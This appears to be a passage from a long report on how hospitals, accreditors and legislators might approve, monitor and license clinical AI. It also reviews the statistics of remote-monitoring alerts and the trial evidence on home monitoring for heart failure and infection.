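Some of these steps are easier with software than with physicians. A hospital could approve a program to propose diuretic doses for adults, up to a fixed maximum, and block its proposals when a patient's kidney function is below a set level. Software can enforce such limits automatically, whereas a physician can exceed written privileges. The hospital can also run the program on a thousand old cases overnight, which would be impractical to ask of a physician, and compare its answers with what physicians ordered and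 how the patients did.

Suspending an AI program is also simpler than suspending a clinician, because a hospital can switch the program off the same day without a hearing or appeal. But the hospital needs a plan for working without it. If one nurse has been monitoring 40 patients with the program's help, the hospital may need two more nurses by that evening.

A physician's skills usually change slowly, but a software update can change how an AI system behaves overnight. An approval should therefore name a version and lapse when that version changes, at least until someone has repeated the important tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets developers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and the tests they must pass, so that developers can make those changes without a new application each time. *ATA Action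 Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the telemedicine industry's lobbying group called for such plans for generative AI, along with accountability for manufacturers. A hospital would still need notice of each change, because an update that does well in the developer's tests could do worse with the hospital's own patients.

Performance can also get worse when nobody has changed the software. A programme might start accepting older patients, or switch to a cheaper scale.

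Using one system in many homes creates a different problem. Physicians make different mistakes, so a colleague may catch an error, but every copy of a system can misread the same kind of weight in the same way. If a system misinterpreted one weight in 1,000 and read 50,000 a day across the country, it would make 50 errors a day. A programme that treated 25 patients a year and weighed each one daily for five days would see one error about every eight years.

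A physician also has a single professional history that follows them from job to job, but the Data Bank keeps no files on software. A developer can retire a product with a poor record and sell a related one under another name, and a hospital would have to ask the developer how the two are connected.

The distinction between informal advice and a formal consultation may help a hospital decide how thoroughly to check an AI program. A program that offers a physician an idea resembles a colleague giving informal advice, while one whose reading enters the record as the result is closer to a consultant. But the comparison with a colleague no longer fits a program that advises on every patient every morning, because it could influence care more than any consultant with privileges, even if a physician signs every order.

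### Local validation and monitoring

The main US guidance on how hospitals should approve AI is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in 2025 by the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which works with care providers, technology companies and patient groups. The guidance advises each organisation to put someone with suitable technical knowledge in charge of AI, write policies for choosing and overseeing tools, and keep its governing body informed about their use and any harm. An existing committee can do this work. A separate element covers confidential reporting of safety events.

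Before buying a tool, the organisation should ask the vendor how it tested the tool for its intended use, how it looked for bias, and whether it will adjust or validate the tool on a sample that represents the patients who will use it. Joint Commission and CHAI give the example of a tool developed mainly with data from younger, healthy people, which may perform worse in older people. Most hospital-at-home programmes would need to consider this risk.

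Local validation means testing a system on an organisation's own patients. For the diuretic program, a hospital could begin with the records of past home patients. It could then run the program for a few weeks with its proposals hidden from the treating team, and compare them with the physicians' orders and the patients' later weights and kidney tests. It would need to examine the results separately for people over 75 or with kidney disease. Ward records would be a poor substitute for home records, because a nurse on a ward uses a maintained scale and can see what the patient is wearing.

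Small programmes will find it difficult to test an AI system on enough patients. If a system makes a dangerous proposal for one patient in 50, a hospital that tests it on 25 patients, at least a year's cases for many programmes, has about a 60% chance of seeing no dangerous proposals. It would need about 150 patients for a 95% chance of seeing even one. Hospitals could reach that number by pooling their results, provided that they used the same version of the system and recorded errors in the same way.

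The guidance recommends monitoring AI tools after deployment in proportion to their risk. Tools that inform or drive clinical decisions need more frequent checks than those that help with paperwork. Suggested methods include comparing outputs with known values, tracking relevant patient outcomes and keeping a dashboard. Vendors and the people who monitor a tool should have a clear way to communicate, because a change to the model may require an unplanned check. When it negotiates the contract, the hospital should settle who will do the monitoring.

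The guidance lets hospitals use vendor-supplied monitoring. This may be the only option for a small hospital or ambulance agency with no data staff, but the vendor would then be reporting on its own product. As a reasonable compromise, the vendor could run the dashboard while a clinician from the programme reads a random sample of cases each month, including some in which the software raised no concern.

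The Joint Commission and CHAI describe their document as initial and high-level, and it doesn't specify a minimum accuracy, a sample size or how often to repeat checks. A hospital could therefore follow it carefully and still approve a poor tool.

### Certification of organisations

In early June 2026, the Joint Commission began offering organisations a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI. According to the trade magazine 24x7, it is for hospitals, critical access hospitals and health systems, and covers governance, data management, bias, the monitoring of safety and performance, and education and transparency. It doesn't validate or certify AI products, so it is closer to a hospital's accreditation than to a doctor's credentials. A certificate is evidence that an organisation has a process for judging its dosing software, but another hospital that buys the same software still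 has to do its own tests.

Accounts differ on who can apply. 24x7 reported that the plan in 2025 was to offer certification to all of the more than 22,000 organisations that the Joint Commission accredits or certifies. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that any healthcare organisation may apply, accredited or not. A copy of the press release in MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification* (2026), dated 29 June, says the programme recognises "organizations in the U.S." and doesn't list types of hospital. In *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026), Joint Commission leaders say it should work for small rural clinics as well as major health systems.

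An ambulance agency or telehealth company may therefore be able to apply, but none of these announcements mentions either. They contain no separate standards for care in homes or ambulances, and no formal extension to the organisations that provide it.

Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), the largest health network in New Jersey, announced in July that it was the first in the country to earn the certification. The review covered how the network manages AI safety, oversight, privacy, transparency and staff training. Smaller organisations can use governance playbooks that CHAI released just before the certification. More than 100 healthcare organisations, including community health centres, helped write the playbooks, which include a part on managing third parties, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

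URAC, another private accreditor, has a separate programme for AI governance in health care. In August 2026, it awarded the programme's first accreditations to Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*).

### What 307,000 test calls can show

A hospital that approves a conversational system will depend heavily on the developer's own tests, much as it depends on a distant site's file on a physician. *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest such tests, of Hippocratic AI's voice system. The system calls patients to educate them, follow up on their care and handle administrative tasks, but it is not meant to diagnose.

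More than 6,200 US clinicians, nearly all of them nurses, tested the system in about 307,000 calls and flagged possible errors. Nurses reviewed the flagged calls first, and physicians settled the cases that needed a further opinion. Across four successive versions, the rate of correct medical advice rose from about 80% in the earliest to 99.38% in the latest. In the latest version, 0.07% of advice was wrong in a way that might cause minor harm, and the reviewers found none that raised a concern about severe harm.

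Testing on this scale can find errors that a few hundred calls would miss. But when a test of *n* independent calls finds no severe errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If all 307,000 calls had tested one version, that limit would be roughly one call in 100,000. The calls were spread over four versions, so the limit for the latest is higher. If 99.38% of calls with advice received fully correct advice, about 620 in every 100,000 such calls would not.

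The testers also differed from real patients because a nurse on a test call knows which symptoms matter and can describe them clearly, while a patient may be breathless, hard of hearing or unsure which tablet is the diuretic. The woman with heart failure would report her weight honestly without thinking to mention the coat, and a reviewer reading the transcript wouldn't know about it. The study didn't measure outcomes for real patients or test whether human nurses would have done better or worse on the same calls.

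The improvement between versions shows that testing helped the developer find and fix mistakes. It also shows how much a new version can change, so a hospital shouldn't apply an old result to a new model. In terms of the 2011 rule, the study belongs in the file the distant site sends. It could justify a supervised trial of follow-up calls, but the hospital would still have to review how the system performs with its own patients. The study offers little support for letting the system change a dose, because it didn't test that.

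### Proposals to license AI

Hospital approval doesn't protect people who use an AI service without going through a hospital. Several writers have therefore proposed that governments license clinical AI. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman and colleagues, 2025) suggested adapting the system for licensing clinicians, and Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) also proposed licensing. Licensing appeals because it covers a role. Device regulation works best when a product has a narrow, fixed purpose, but a conversational system might discuss a rash and a diuretic within a few minutes. A clinician's licence allows for that breadth. It also requires examinations and supervised practice, and a board can revoke it.

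The most detailed legal text is *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Bills based on earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and the institute posted version 2.1 on 25 September, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). The details here are from version 2.0, published in August.

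Under this model bill, the company that runs the service holds the licence. Whether it needs one depends on how independently the AI acts and how serious the patient's condition is. Every fully autonomous service needs a licence. Software that acts under a clinician's supervision needs one for most purposes beyond simple prevention. Advice about non-critical chronic conditions is exempt, whether it goes to a clinician or directly to a patient.

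A new company starts with a provisional licence, normally for two years, during which the state can limit its patients, locations and tasks, or require physicians to review a set number of its decisions (Utah's pilot reduces physician review in stages). To get a full licence, the service must perform at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider in the same or a similar specialty. It must then report its performance every year, and the state can suspend the licence if safety gets worse. The company also needs malpractice insurance, a bond of at least $50,000, and a physician as medical director if its AI acts, whether or not it is supervised.

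The state's approval rules cover defined tasks, test results and suspension, but several provisions weaken the checks. Companies must keep a record of every version for two years so that the state can replay a decision, which would be valuable after a patient's fall. The requirement excludes parts the company can't access, such as a general-purpose language model from another supplier. Many conversational services are built on such models, so the state might be unable to replay the part that produced the advice.

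The limits on a provisional service also have a large exception. The company may treat patients outside its permitted area or above its permitted number if they consent and a physician confirms, by referral or attestation, that they meet one of several criteria. These include having multiple chronic conditions or living in an area with a shortage of clinicians. The exception would help people with few alternatives, but it would also admit some of the sickest patients while the service was still provisional.

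If the state does not decide within 90 days, the company automatically gets a provisional licence after swearing that it meets the requirements. That licence lasts only until the state decides or another 90 days pass. New rules that materially restrict these services need a two-thirds vote of a nine-member advisory board, so four members could block such a rule. Other licensing boards, including the state medical board, could not restrict a licensed service.

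Under the model bill, the medical director has much less responsibility than a medical director in an ambulance service. The director is in charge of safety protocols, escalation and quality, but holding the title does not by itself make the director liable for what the AI does.

In the invented case, the hospital's dosing software would probably be exempt from licensing because a physician decides whether to follow it. That exemption becomes doubtful if physicians rely on the software instead of their own judgement in a critical or time-sensitive case, so whether the company needs a licence could depend on its customers' automation bias. The chatbot on the patient's phone would probably be exempt too, since it gives advice about a chronic condition and leaves her to act on it. She could double her tablets on its advice with no licensed clinician or licensed AI involved.

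The American Legislative Exchange Council's (ALEC's) *Clinical AI Services Act* is nearly the same text. ALEC brings together mostly conservative state legislators and private organisations to write model bills. It labels the text a draft submitted by a member, and the draft becomes official policy only if the legislators on ALEC's board approve it.

In Congress, H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, deals only with prescribing. Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced it in January 2025. It would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs under federal law if the state had authorised the system and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. The Cicero bill has a class of licence that doesn't depend on FDA clearance, so a service could hold a licence in a state that passed that bill and still not qualify under H.R. 238.

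### Whether only people should hold licences

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' organisation, opposes licensing AI as a physician. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* answers "Not AI", and an AMA press release distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine.

The best reason for this position is that a licence puts a person's career at stake. A physician who keeps harming patients has to explain the decisions to a board and can lose the right to practise anywhere in the state. A company can close, sell its software and leave its former managers free to start again. Licensing a person also keeps one identifiable person responsible for noticing when a case doesn't fit the usual pattern.

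Supporters of licensing can reply that companies already answer for medical care through insurance and the courts. The Cicero bill creates a legal relationship between provider and patient, and requires insurance that continues after a company closes. This would give an injured patient someone to sue, though the bill also lets states cap damages for pain and suffering while a service is provisional, except in cases such as gross negligence. Personal responsibility can also mean little, since a physician who signs hundreds of AI decisions a day is easy to identify but may have examined very few of them.

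Another objection is that an examination score is a weaker guide to the rest of an AI system's work than to a student's. A student who can manage complicated heart failure almost certainly knows that clothes add to a patient's weight on the scale, but an AI system can pass a hard examination and still fail on something that simple. Supervised practice partly answers this objection because it tests the system on cases that nobody chose for an examination, but it works only if the supervisors see enough cases and can find out how the patients did.

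The Cicero Institute argues that people will use AI for medical care whatever legislators do, and that licensing it would bring that use under supervision. It also points out that delay can harm patients where clinicians are scarce, and that nurse practitioners and telemedicine gained acceptance through supervised use. The argument about access is serious, particularly for people who would otherwise see nobody. But the institute's bill exempts many of the advisory chatbots people already use, so much of that care would remain unsupervised.

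The AMA leaves some room for AI to take on clinical work. Under its October 2026 framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision, AI must earn clinical authority through evidence. The framework includes four questions to guide decisions on liability and licensure, according to *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026).

For care under a hospital or ambulance service, privileging is a better model for AI systems than licensing. The organisation can approve one version of a system for one task, put a named clinician in charge, and withdraw approval if it finds a problem in its own cases. Licensing is much easier to justify when a company treats patients directly, because no hospital or ambulance service can grant or refuse permission.

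State medical boards have not yet settled on an approach. FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* describes a group that will write a report and recommendations or model guidelines for the boards. The group will focus particularly on AI that works with little or no direct physician supervision. It will examine AI services sold directly to patients, telemedicine businesses, tools inside health systems, and state programmes that relax rules for trials. The announcement gives no date for the report. The group's recommendations won't bind the boards, and changing who may hold a licence would generally require state legislation.

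## Remote monitoring and the response to an AI alert

A hospital can approve the right software and clinicians and still fail a patient at home if nobody acts when her measurements get worse. In remote monitoring, each measurement passes through several devices and people before anyone can act on it.

### From the sensor to the visit

Suppose the woman with heart failure has finished her hospital stay at home and now steps on a connected scale every morning. The scale sends her weight to a tablet, which forwards it over the mobile network. AI software combines it with her other readings to estimate the risk that she will soon become seriously ill. If the risk passes a set threshold, an alert appears on a nurse's screen. The nurse decides how urgent the alert is (triage), telephones the patient, and if necessary asks a physician to change her treatment or sends someone to see her.

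| Step | What can fail | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Flat battery, loose sensor, weight taken in a coat | The patient, a relative or a visitor |
| Transmission | Lost signal, unplugged tablet | The vendor, if it looks for missing readings |
| Risk estimate | Software that works badly for patients like her | Someone who compares estimates with outcomes |
| Alert | Threshold too high, message sent to the wrong team | Often nobody until she is in hospital |
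| Triage | Nobody on duty, true alert dismissed | The next shift, if open alerts stay on the screen |
| Call or visit | No answer, nobody free to go | The nurse who made the call |

Remote monitoring can miss even simple measurements. Patients in Tele-HF, an American heart-failure trial, called an automated line each day and typed in their weight. The question about weight usually came last, according to *Assessing the reliability of self-reported weight for the management of heart failure*, so a patient who hung up early left out a number that clinicians might use to adjust her diuretic.

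Transmission can also fail. *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure* (Spethmann, Hindricks and colleagues, 2024) describes OptiLink-HF, a German trial of implanted heart devices that sent an alarm when fluid built up in the chest. The treating physicians never received 24% of the alarms.

The software can also miss a deterioration when every reading is correct and arrives on time. Spethmann and colleagues point out that body weight is a poor guide to rising pressure inside the heart, the earliest sign of deterioration. Changing the weight threshold for an alert cannot fix this.

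### Why a missed alert is harder to find at home

On a ward, staff often discover a missed alert by accident. A nurse bringing medication sees that a patient is breathless, looks at the monitor, and realises it should have sounded.

When a patient is monitored at home, nobody sees both the patient and the screen, so an alert that the software fails to raise can go unnoticed. For example, a daughter may see that her mother, who has heart failure, is short of breath, but not know that the software should have alerted the monitoring nurse, whose display looks normal. If the mother goes to the emergency department, the staff treat her heart failure. Because the condition is common, they have no reason to ask what her home scale recorded days earlier.

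The nurse finds out that an alert was false as soon as the patient answers the phone and says she feels fine. Managers therefore hear much more about false alerts than about missed ones, and may raise the alert threshold to reduce complaints.

The hardest fault to find is a silent failure, in which part of the system stops working without producing an error message. A screen with no alerts looks the same whether every patient is well or the server has stopped processing their readings.

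### How many alerts are right

Three measures describe how well an alert works. Sensitivity is the share of real deteriorations that trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of days without a deterioration that also have no alert. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that correspond to a real deterioration. This measure matters most to the nurse who has to answer the alerts.

The following numbers are illustrative. A programme monitors 40 patients for 25 days, or 1,000 patient-days, and patients deteriorate on 20 of those days. With a sensitivity of 80%, the software raises 16 true alerts and misses 4 deteriorations. On the other 980 days, a specificity of 90% means 882 days without an alert and 98 false alerts. The nurses receive 114 alerts, and 16 of them are right:

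Positive predictive value = 16 / (16 + 98) = 14%

Most alerts are false because uneventful days outnumber days with a deterioration by 49 to 1, not because the software is especially bad. Even a small error rate on uneventful days produces many false alerts. If the programme used the same software for healthier patients, with 2 deteriorations in 1,000 days, fewer than 2% of alerts would be right. To estimate how many false alerts to expect, a hospital therefore needs to know how often its own patients deteriorate, as well as the vendor's figures for sensitivity and specificity.

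Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The software in the example is right on 898 of the 1,000 days, or about 90%. A program that never raised an alert would be right on 98% of days but would miss every deterioration.

A programme can change the balance by moving the threshold. The next table adds a lower and a higher threshold. Its values are invented but plausible, and it allows ten minutes of a nurse's time for each alert.

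| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Missed | Alerts that are right | Nurse hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 75% | 19 | 245 | 1 | 7% | 44 |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 4 | 14% | 19 |
| High | 60% | 95% | 12 | 49 | 8 | 20% | 10 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one finds three more deteriorations and takes 25 more hours of nursing, about eight hours for each. That time may be well spent if an early call prevents a death, but wasted if the patient would have rung the team herself that afternoon. Choosing the threshold is therefore a clinical and staffing decision, which a hospital leaves to the vendor if it accepts the default.

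The hours in the table also leave out alert fatigue, the tendency of staff to pay less attention to alerts after many false ones. Suppose the nurses in the middle row wrongly dismiss a quarter of the true alerts. The vendor's sensitivity figure would still be 80%, but only 12 of the 20 deteriorations would get a response. That is no better than the high threshold with perfectly attentive nurses, and the staff would have nearly twice the work.

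### The 2026 trial after serious infection

A large American trial called ACCOMPLISH found that whether monitoring helps patients depends on much more than the alerts. The trial, reported in *Remote Monitoring Approaches to Reduce Readmissions After Infection and Sepsis* (Yende, Talisa and colleagues, 2026), studied 1,286 adults who had gone home after treatment for a lung infection, COVID-19 or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It randomly assigned 399 to usual care and the rest to one of four kinds of monitoring.

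Monitored patients received symptom questions on a phone or other device twice a week for up to 90 days. Some answered a short set of questions about infection, and others a broader set that also covered heart failure and chronic lung disease. Worrying answers triggered a medium or high alert. In two groups, four nurses responded to the alerts and worked with the patient's own clinicians. In the other two, the team had two nurses and two nurse practitioners, who could diagnose problems, order tests and start treatment.

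None of the four approaches increased the time patients spent alive and at home over 90 days. Between 36% and 44% of patients in the monitored groups went back into hospital at least once, compared with 38% of patients who received usual care.

About 40% of the patients assigned to monitoring never enrolled, and 44% of the questionnaires went unanswered. However, the results were similar among patients who did take part. Nurses responded to more than 94% of the alerts, so Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises intensive-care research, concluded that neglect of alerts was not the main limitation.

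The response to an alert may have added too little to usual care. Patients who had triggered an alert told interviewers that the follow-up was mostly advice to see their primary care doctor or go to the emergency department. Usual care was also good. It included a nurse's call in the first week, and 79% of the usual-care patients insured by UPMC, the health system that ran the trial, saw a primary care clinician within 30 days. According to a UPMC press release (2026), lead author Sachin Yende thinks this may explain why monitoring offered so little extra.

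The results for older patients are more worrying. Among people aged 65 or over, 48% of those monitored by the standard team and 39% of those monitored by the enhanced team returned to hospital, compared with 30% in usual care. Yende and colleagues suggest that alerts may have led clinicians to readmit patients. Some of those admissions may have been timely, but older monitored patients also had fewer days alive and at home, and there's no sign that the extra admissions helped them. Younger patients showed a trend in the other direction, so the finding needs confirmation. Until then, programmes shouldn't assume that extra monitoring is harmless.

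ACCOMPLISH tested fixed questionnaires, not sensors or AI-generated alerts, although a predictive model helped choose the patients by identifying those likely to be readmitted. The trial also provides little evidence about alert fatigue, because it produced only about 3,600 alerts in nearly four years, fewer than three a day for both teams combined.

### Trials in heart failure

Researchers have tested remote monitoring far more often in heart failure. *Non-Invasive Telemonitoring in Heart Failure*, a 2025 review of 32 randomised trials with 13,294 patients, found inconsistent effects on deaths and on readmissions for heart failure.

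The most encouraging large trial is TIM-HF2, reported in *Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure (TIM-HF2)* (Koehler, Koehler and colleagues, 2018). It compared monitoring with usual care in 1,538 Germans who had been in hospital for heart failure within the past year, nearly all of whom had mild or moderate symptoms. Monitored patients sent their weight, blood pressure, heart rhythm, oxygen level and a rating of their own health to a centre in Berlin every day. Software used these data and a blood test repeated every three months to help staff decide which patients to look at first.

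Four physicians and five nurses worked full time at the centre during the day, seven days a week. From 4 p.m. to 8 a.m., one physician was on call at the centre and another at home. When a patient's data did not arrive, staff contacted that patient within 24 hours.

Monitored patients lost an average of 17.8 days a year to death or unplanned cardiovascular hospital stays, against 24.2 days with usual care. Sixty-one monitored patients died, compared with 89 in the usual-care group. The main result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), and the difference in mortality fell just short of significance (p = 0.063) in a further analysis that counted deaths up to day 393 for all patients. NIHR Evidence's *Telemedicine programme can prolong life for heart failure patients*, a commentary from Britain's public funder of health research, described the results as persuasive but predicted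 that the service would be expensive, and called for more detail on what usual care had involved.

Other large trials found no benefit on their main measure. *Digital Health Technologies for Post-Discharge Care after Heart Failure Hospitalisation* reports that Tele-HF, a keypad-based trial with 1,653 patients, was one of them. BEAT-HF, in California, had more staff. According to its protocol, *A remote monitoring and telephone nurse coaching intervention to reduce readmissions*, call-centre nurses coached patients by telephone and called them and their physicians when an alert came in. Among its 1,437 patients, monitoring did not reduce readmissions compared with usual care, but adherence to the monitoring was only 52%, as *Remote Monitoring in Chronic Heart Failure Patients* notes.

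*Remote management of heart failure using implantable electronic devices* reports the results of REM-HF, an English trial of 1,650 people whose implanted heart devices could send data to the clinic. Over a median of 2.8 years, 42.4% of the monitored patients died or had an unplanned cardiovascular admission, against 40.8% of the others. Poor adherence can't explain this lack of benefit, because only 4.3% of patients dropped out.

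### Does round-the-clock response explain the difference?

In TIM-HF2, physicians in Berlin were on duty all night. A 2026 review, *Digital Medicine in the Management of Heart Failure*, stresses the continuous presence of clinicians in the trial and their plan for responding when a patient got worse.

OptiLink-HF, a trial that found no benefit, also supports this view. Physicians had two working days to respond to an alarm, and Spethmann and colleagues report that the response was inappropriate in 40% of cases. Most often the physician did not take suitable medical action. In other cases nobody contacted the patient, or the call came too late, often because of a weekend or public holiday. If the 40% refers to alarms that got through, fewer than half of all alarms both arrived and led to a proper response. A later analysis suggested that patients did better when staff handled the alarms properly,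 although these patients may also have had better care in other ways.

The rest of the evidence fits less well. TIM-HF, the Berlin group's earlier trial, also had a centre open day and night, but it did not reduce deaths. In IN-TIME, a trial of 664 patients with implanted devices, nurses at the study centres interviewed patients about abnormal readings and discussed them with physicians. Only 3.0% of the monitored patients died, compared with 8.2% of the others. In a third German trial, INH, specialist nurses telephoned patients to go through readings the patients had taken themselves. This did not reduce the combined outcome of death or readmission, but deaths alone fell.

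The work the Berlin staff did may matter more than their hours. They changed patients' medicines 3,546 times and sent patients to an emergency department or arranged an unplanned admission only 100 times. Koehler and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to better use of standard heart-failure drugs and timely changes in diuretic doses, which a daytime service could largely manage. They had also used the results of TIM-HF to choose patients more likely to benefit, recruiting people with a recent hospital stay and excluding those with major depression.

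The trials suggest that monitoring works best when the people who receive the data can change the treatment and do so promptly. They don't show that night staffing made the difference. Testing that would mean giving two groups the same monitoring and daytime team, but only one of them night cover. A hospital-at-home programme needs night cover before such a trial can be done, because its patients are sick enough to need help at night, but a service for stable patients might reasonably spend the money on more daytime nurses.

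### Accurate predictions and better outcomes

An AI system can predict deterioration accurately without helping anyone. To help, the prediction has to arrive early enough to act on, concern something treatable, and reach someone who wouldn't otherwise have known. Studies of accuracy test only whether the prediction is correct, not whether it meets these conditions.

*Telemedicine in Cardiology* reports that HeartLogic, an algorithm that monitors for worsening heart failure, detected clinically relevant events, and that following up patients after an alert seemed more efficient than seeing them on a fixed schedule. Greater efficiency would help a clinic with too few appointments, but it doesn't establish that the patients lived longer or stayed out of hospital.

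In TIM-HF2 the software was one part of a service that also included nurses, physicians, patient education and monthly telephone calls. The trial compared the whole service with usual care, so its results can't show how much the software contributed. None of the trials above compared AI-generated alerts with simpler ones, such as an alert for any weight gain of two kilograms, while keeping the staff the same.

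Recent reports from home programmes also don't isolate the effect of alerts. ICT&health's *Virtual wards offer alternative care for heart rhythm patients* (2026) describes a year-long evaluation in Leicester, England, of 91 people with acute atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) treated on a virtual ward and 91 treated in hospital. Deaths, readmissions and emergency visits within 30 days were similar, though the groups were too small to rule out an important difference in deaths. Specialists reviewed the heart tracings and other readings and made the treatment decisions, so the result can't be credited to an alert. The Mayo Clinic's study of kidney infections treated at home, *Patient Characteristics and Clinical Outcomes of Acute Pyelonephritis*, reports no deaths in a programme that paired real-time alerts with paramedics on demand, but it didn't test the programme without the alerts.

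Buyers of machine-learning products have reason to be careful. *Using Machine Learning to Improve Patient Safety in the Home* (Feske-Kirby, Whittington and McGaffigan, 2022) draws on interviews by the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit, with people at 14 organisations, including health systems and technology companies. The institute concluded that the products often did not work as expected, and that health systems lacked the staff and infrastructure to use them. The products have improved a great deal since 2022, but better products do not supply the staff needed to use them.

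AI can also affect care without raising any alerts. Spethmann and colleagues describe Telemed5000, a German-Austrian project that explored how AI could fit into a monitoring centre's work. If software ranks several hundred patients by risk and the nurses start at the top, a patient it wrongly ranks near the bottom may get no attention that day. A programme that counted only false and missed alerts would not detect this error.

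### What oversight of alerts requires

Each alert needs a named person who must respond, and a second who takes over if the first doesn't acknowledge it. A team inbox isn't enough, because everyone on the team can assume that a colleague has dealt with the alert. The person responding also needs the authority to act on it. Feske-Kirby and colleagues note that vendors can supply 24-hour nursing call centres, but a vendor's nurse who can only advise the patient to ring her doctor would repeat the weakness that patients described in ACCOMPLISH.

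The time limit for responding to an alert should suit the patient's condition. Germany, where statutory health insurance covers monitoring for some people with heart failure, gives monitoring centres 24 hours to process an alert. If treatment needs to change, the message must reach the patient's main physician within 48 hours, and the centre deals with the patient directly if that physician isn't available. These limits are reasonable for slow weight gain in someone with a chronic illness, but they would be far too long for hospital at home, where emergency staff must be able to arrive within 30 minutes. The time limit should run from when the patient takes the measurement, because starting it when a nurse opens the alert would hide any earlier delay.

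Staff will dismiss most alerts, and in the illustrative example they would usually be right to do so. The programme should record who dismissed each alert, when and why, and check what happened to the patient over the following week. If several patients went into hospital soon after a nurse had marked their alerts as "known problem", either nurses were habitually dismissing alerts they should have acted on or the alert threshold was badly set. The programme can also use these records to check whether one patient's faulty scale is causing half of the false alerts.

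Finding silent failures takes deliberate testing. A programme can create a fictitious patient, feed in a dangerous rise in weight at unannounced times, including Sunday nights, and measure how long someone takes to respond. This tests every step after the tablet. It can't detect a flat battery in a real patient's scale, so the system must also treat a missing reading as a reason to call, as TIM-HF2 did.

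German centres must report each year that they received at least 80% of the expected data. This annual percentage is useful for comparing centres but does little to protect individual patients, because a patient whose readings arrive on 80% of days still has no readings on 73 days a year.

The programme should also review the readings and alerts from the days before every death and unplanned admission, and identify any step that failed. In the illustrative example, this review would reveal the four missed deteriorations. But the programme may not hear about an admission to an unconnected hospital. TIM-HF2 checked its records against those of health insurers and found 262 admissions, out of 2,251, that its own investigators had not reported.

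## Live second opinions in homes and ambulances

A paramedic often visits the patient after a serious alert from their home. The paramedic may then want a physician's judgement before giving a drug or deciding that the patient can safely stay at home. The physician who answers the call must assess the patient remotely and rely on the paramedic for any physical examination.

### Standing protocols and live advice

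Physicians direct paramedics through standing protocols and live advice. A medical director writes the protocols in advance, so a crew can, for example, give aspirin for a suspected heart attack or sugar for low blood glucose without asking anyone. The crew seeks live advice by radio, telephone or video when the protocols don't cover a decision or reserve it for a physician.

Protocols are fast and work without a signal, but each one is a judgement made in advance about a type of patient. If a woman with heart failure appears to have gained weight only because she was weighed in her coat, a paramedic can't learn that from a protocol, so the protocol isn't a second opinion on her dose.

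Countries differ on when paramedics must consult a physician. American paramedics can give many drugs under standing protocols but must wait for a physician before giving the rest. One paramedic told Bai and colleagues that "you can get in trouble for acting without consulting the physician". In the German city of Aachen, paramedics had to call a physician before giving drugs or performing invasive procedures, even when a written procedure covered the case (Kowark, Felzen and colleagues, 2023, *Telemedical support for prehospital emergency medical service in severe emergencies*).

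Community paramedics often work from a third kind of instruction, a clinician's written order for one patient. *Exploring implementation and sustainability of a community paramedicine model to reduce hospitalizations* (Ridgeway, Lampman and colleagues, 2026) describes a Mayo Clinic programme that ran this way. The referring clinician listed the treatments and tests in the shared record, and the paramedic carried them out in the patient's home. Questions went first to the clinician treating the patient and then to the programme's medical director.

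### A live consultation step by step

If the paramedic visiting the woman with heart failure doubts that she needs a double dose, he examines her, records an ECG and calls a physician. In MIGHTy-Heart, a New York trial described in the American College of Cardiology's *Home-Based Heart Failure Program* (2025), paramedics set up a laptop and an internet connection in the patient's home for a video call.

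The information the physician receives depends on the equipment. A radio call carries only the paramedic's description. The Aachen system sent vital signs, sound and video to a centre where the physician also had checklists and treatment guidelines on screen. In a Boston hospital-at-home trial reported in *Remote vs In-home Physician Visits for Hospital-Level Care at Home* (Levine, Paz and colleagues, 2022), nurses or paramedics carried out parts of the examination for the physician and transmitted heart and lung sounds.

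By video, the physician can watch the woman breathe, see whether her ankles are swollen and ask her to stand on the scale again without the coat. The physician can't feel whether her skin is cold or her abdomen tender, and can miss things that nobody thinks to mention. Hess, Czaplik and colleagues (2025) warn in *Comparison of the diagnostic concordance of tele-EMS and EMS physicians* that a remote physician may miss observations that the equipment can't capture. The paramedic sees the rest of the home. In MIGHTy-Heart, paramedics checked medicines, looked for tripping hazards and made sure there was food in the fridge.

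The physician then gives an order, and the paramedic repeats it back before acting. This old radio practice matters even more on a poor video link, where the paramedic may hear "don't double the dose" as "double the dose."

If the physician and the paramedic disagree, the physician's order generally prevails, even over the standing protocol. The order can't authorise a paramedic to go beyond the scope of practice set by state law, and a paramedic who thinks an order is dangerous can decline it and take the matter to the medical director. In practice, the physician's strongest power may be to refuse the patient. Leonardsen, Hardeland and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency medical services providers' perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence*, interviewed 24 ambulance staff in Norway and Sweden. One Norwegian described a confused man whose mouth had begun to droop on the left. A stroke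 had paralysed his right side 13 years earlier, and the neurologist on the phone did not believe he was having a new one. The crew got him admitted after a long argument, and by the next day his whole left side was paralysed. The neurologist's account is missing, but several other interviewees also felt that hospital physicians distrusted them.

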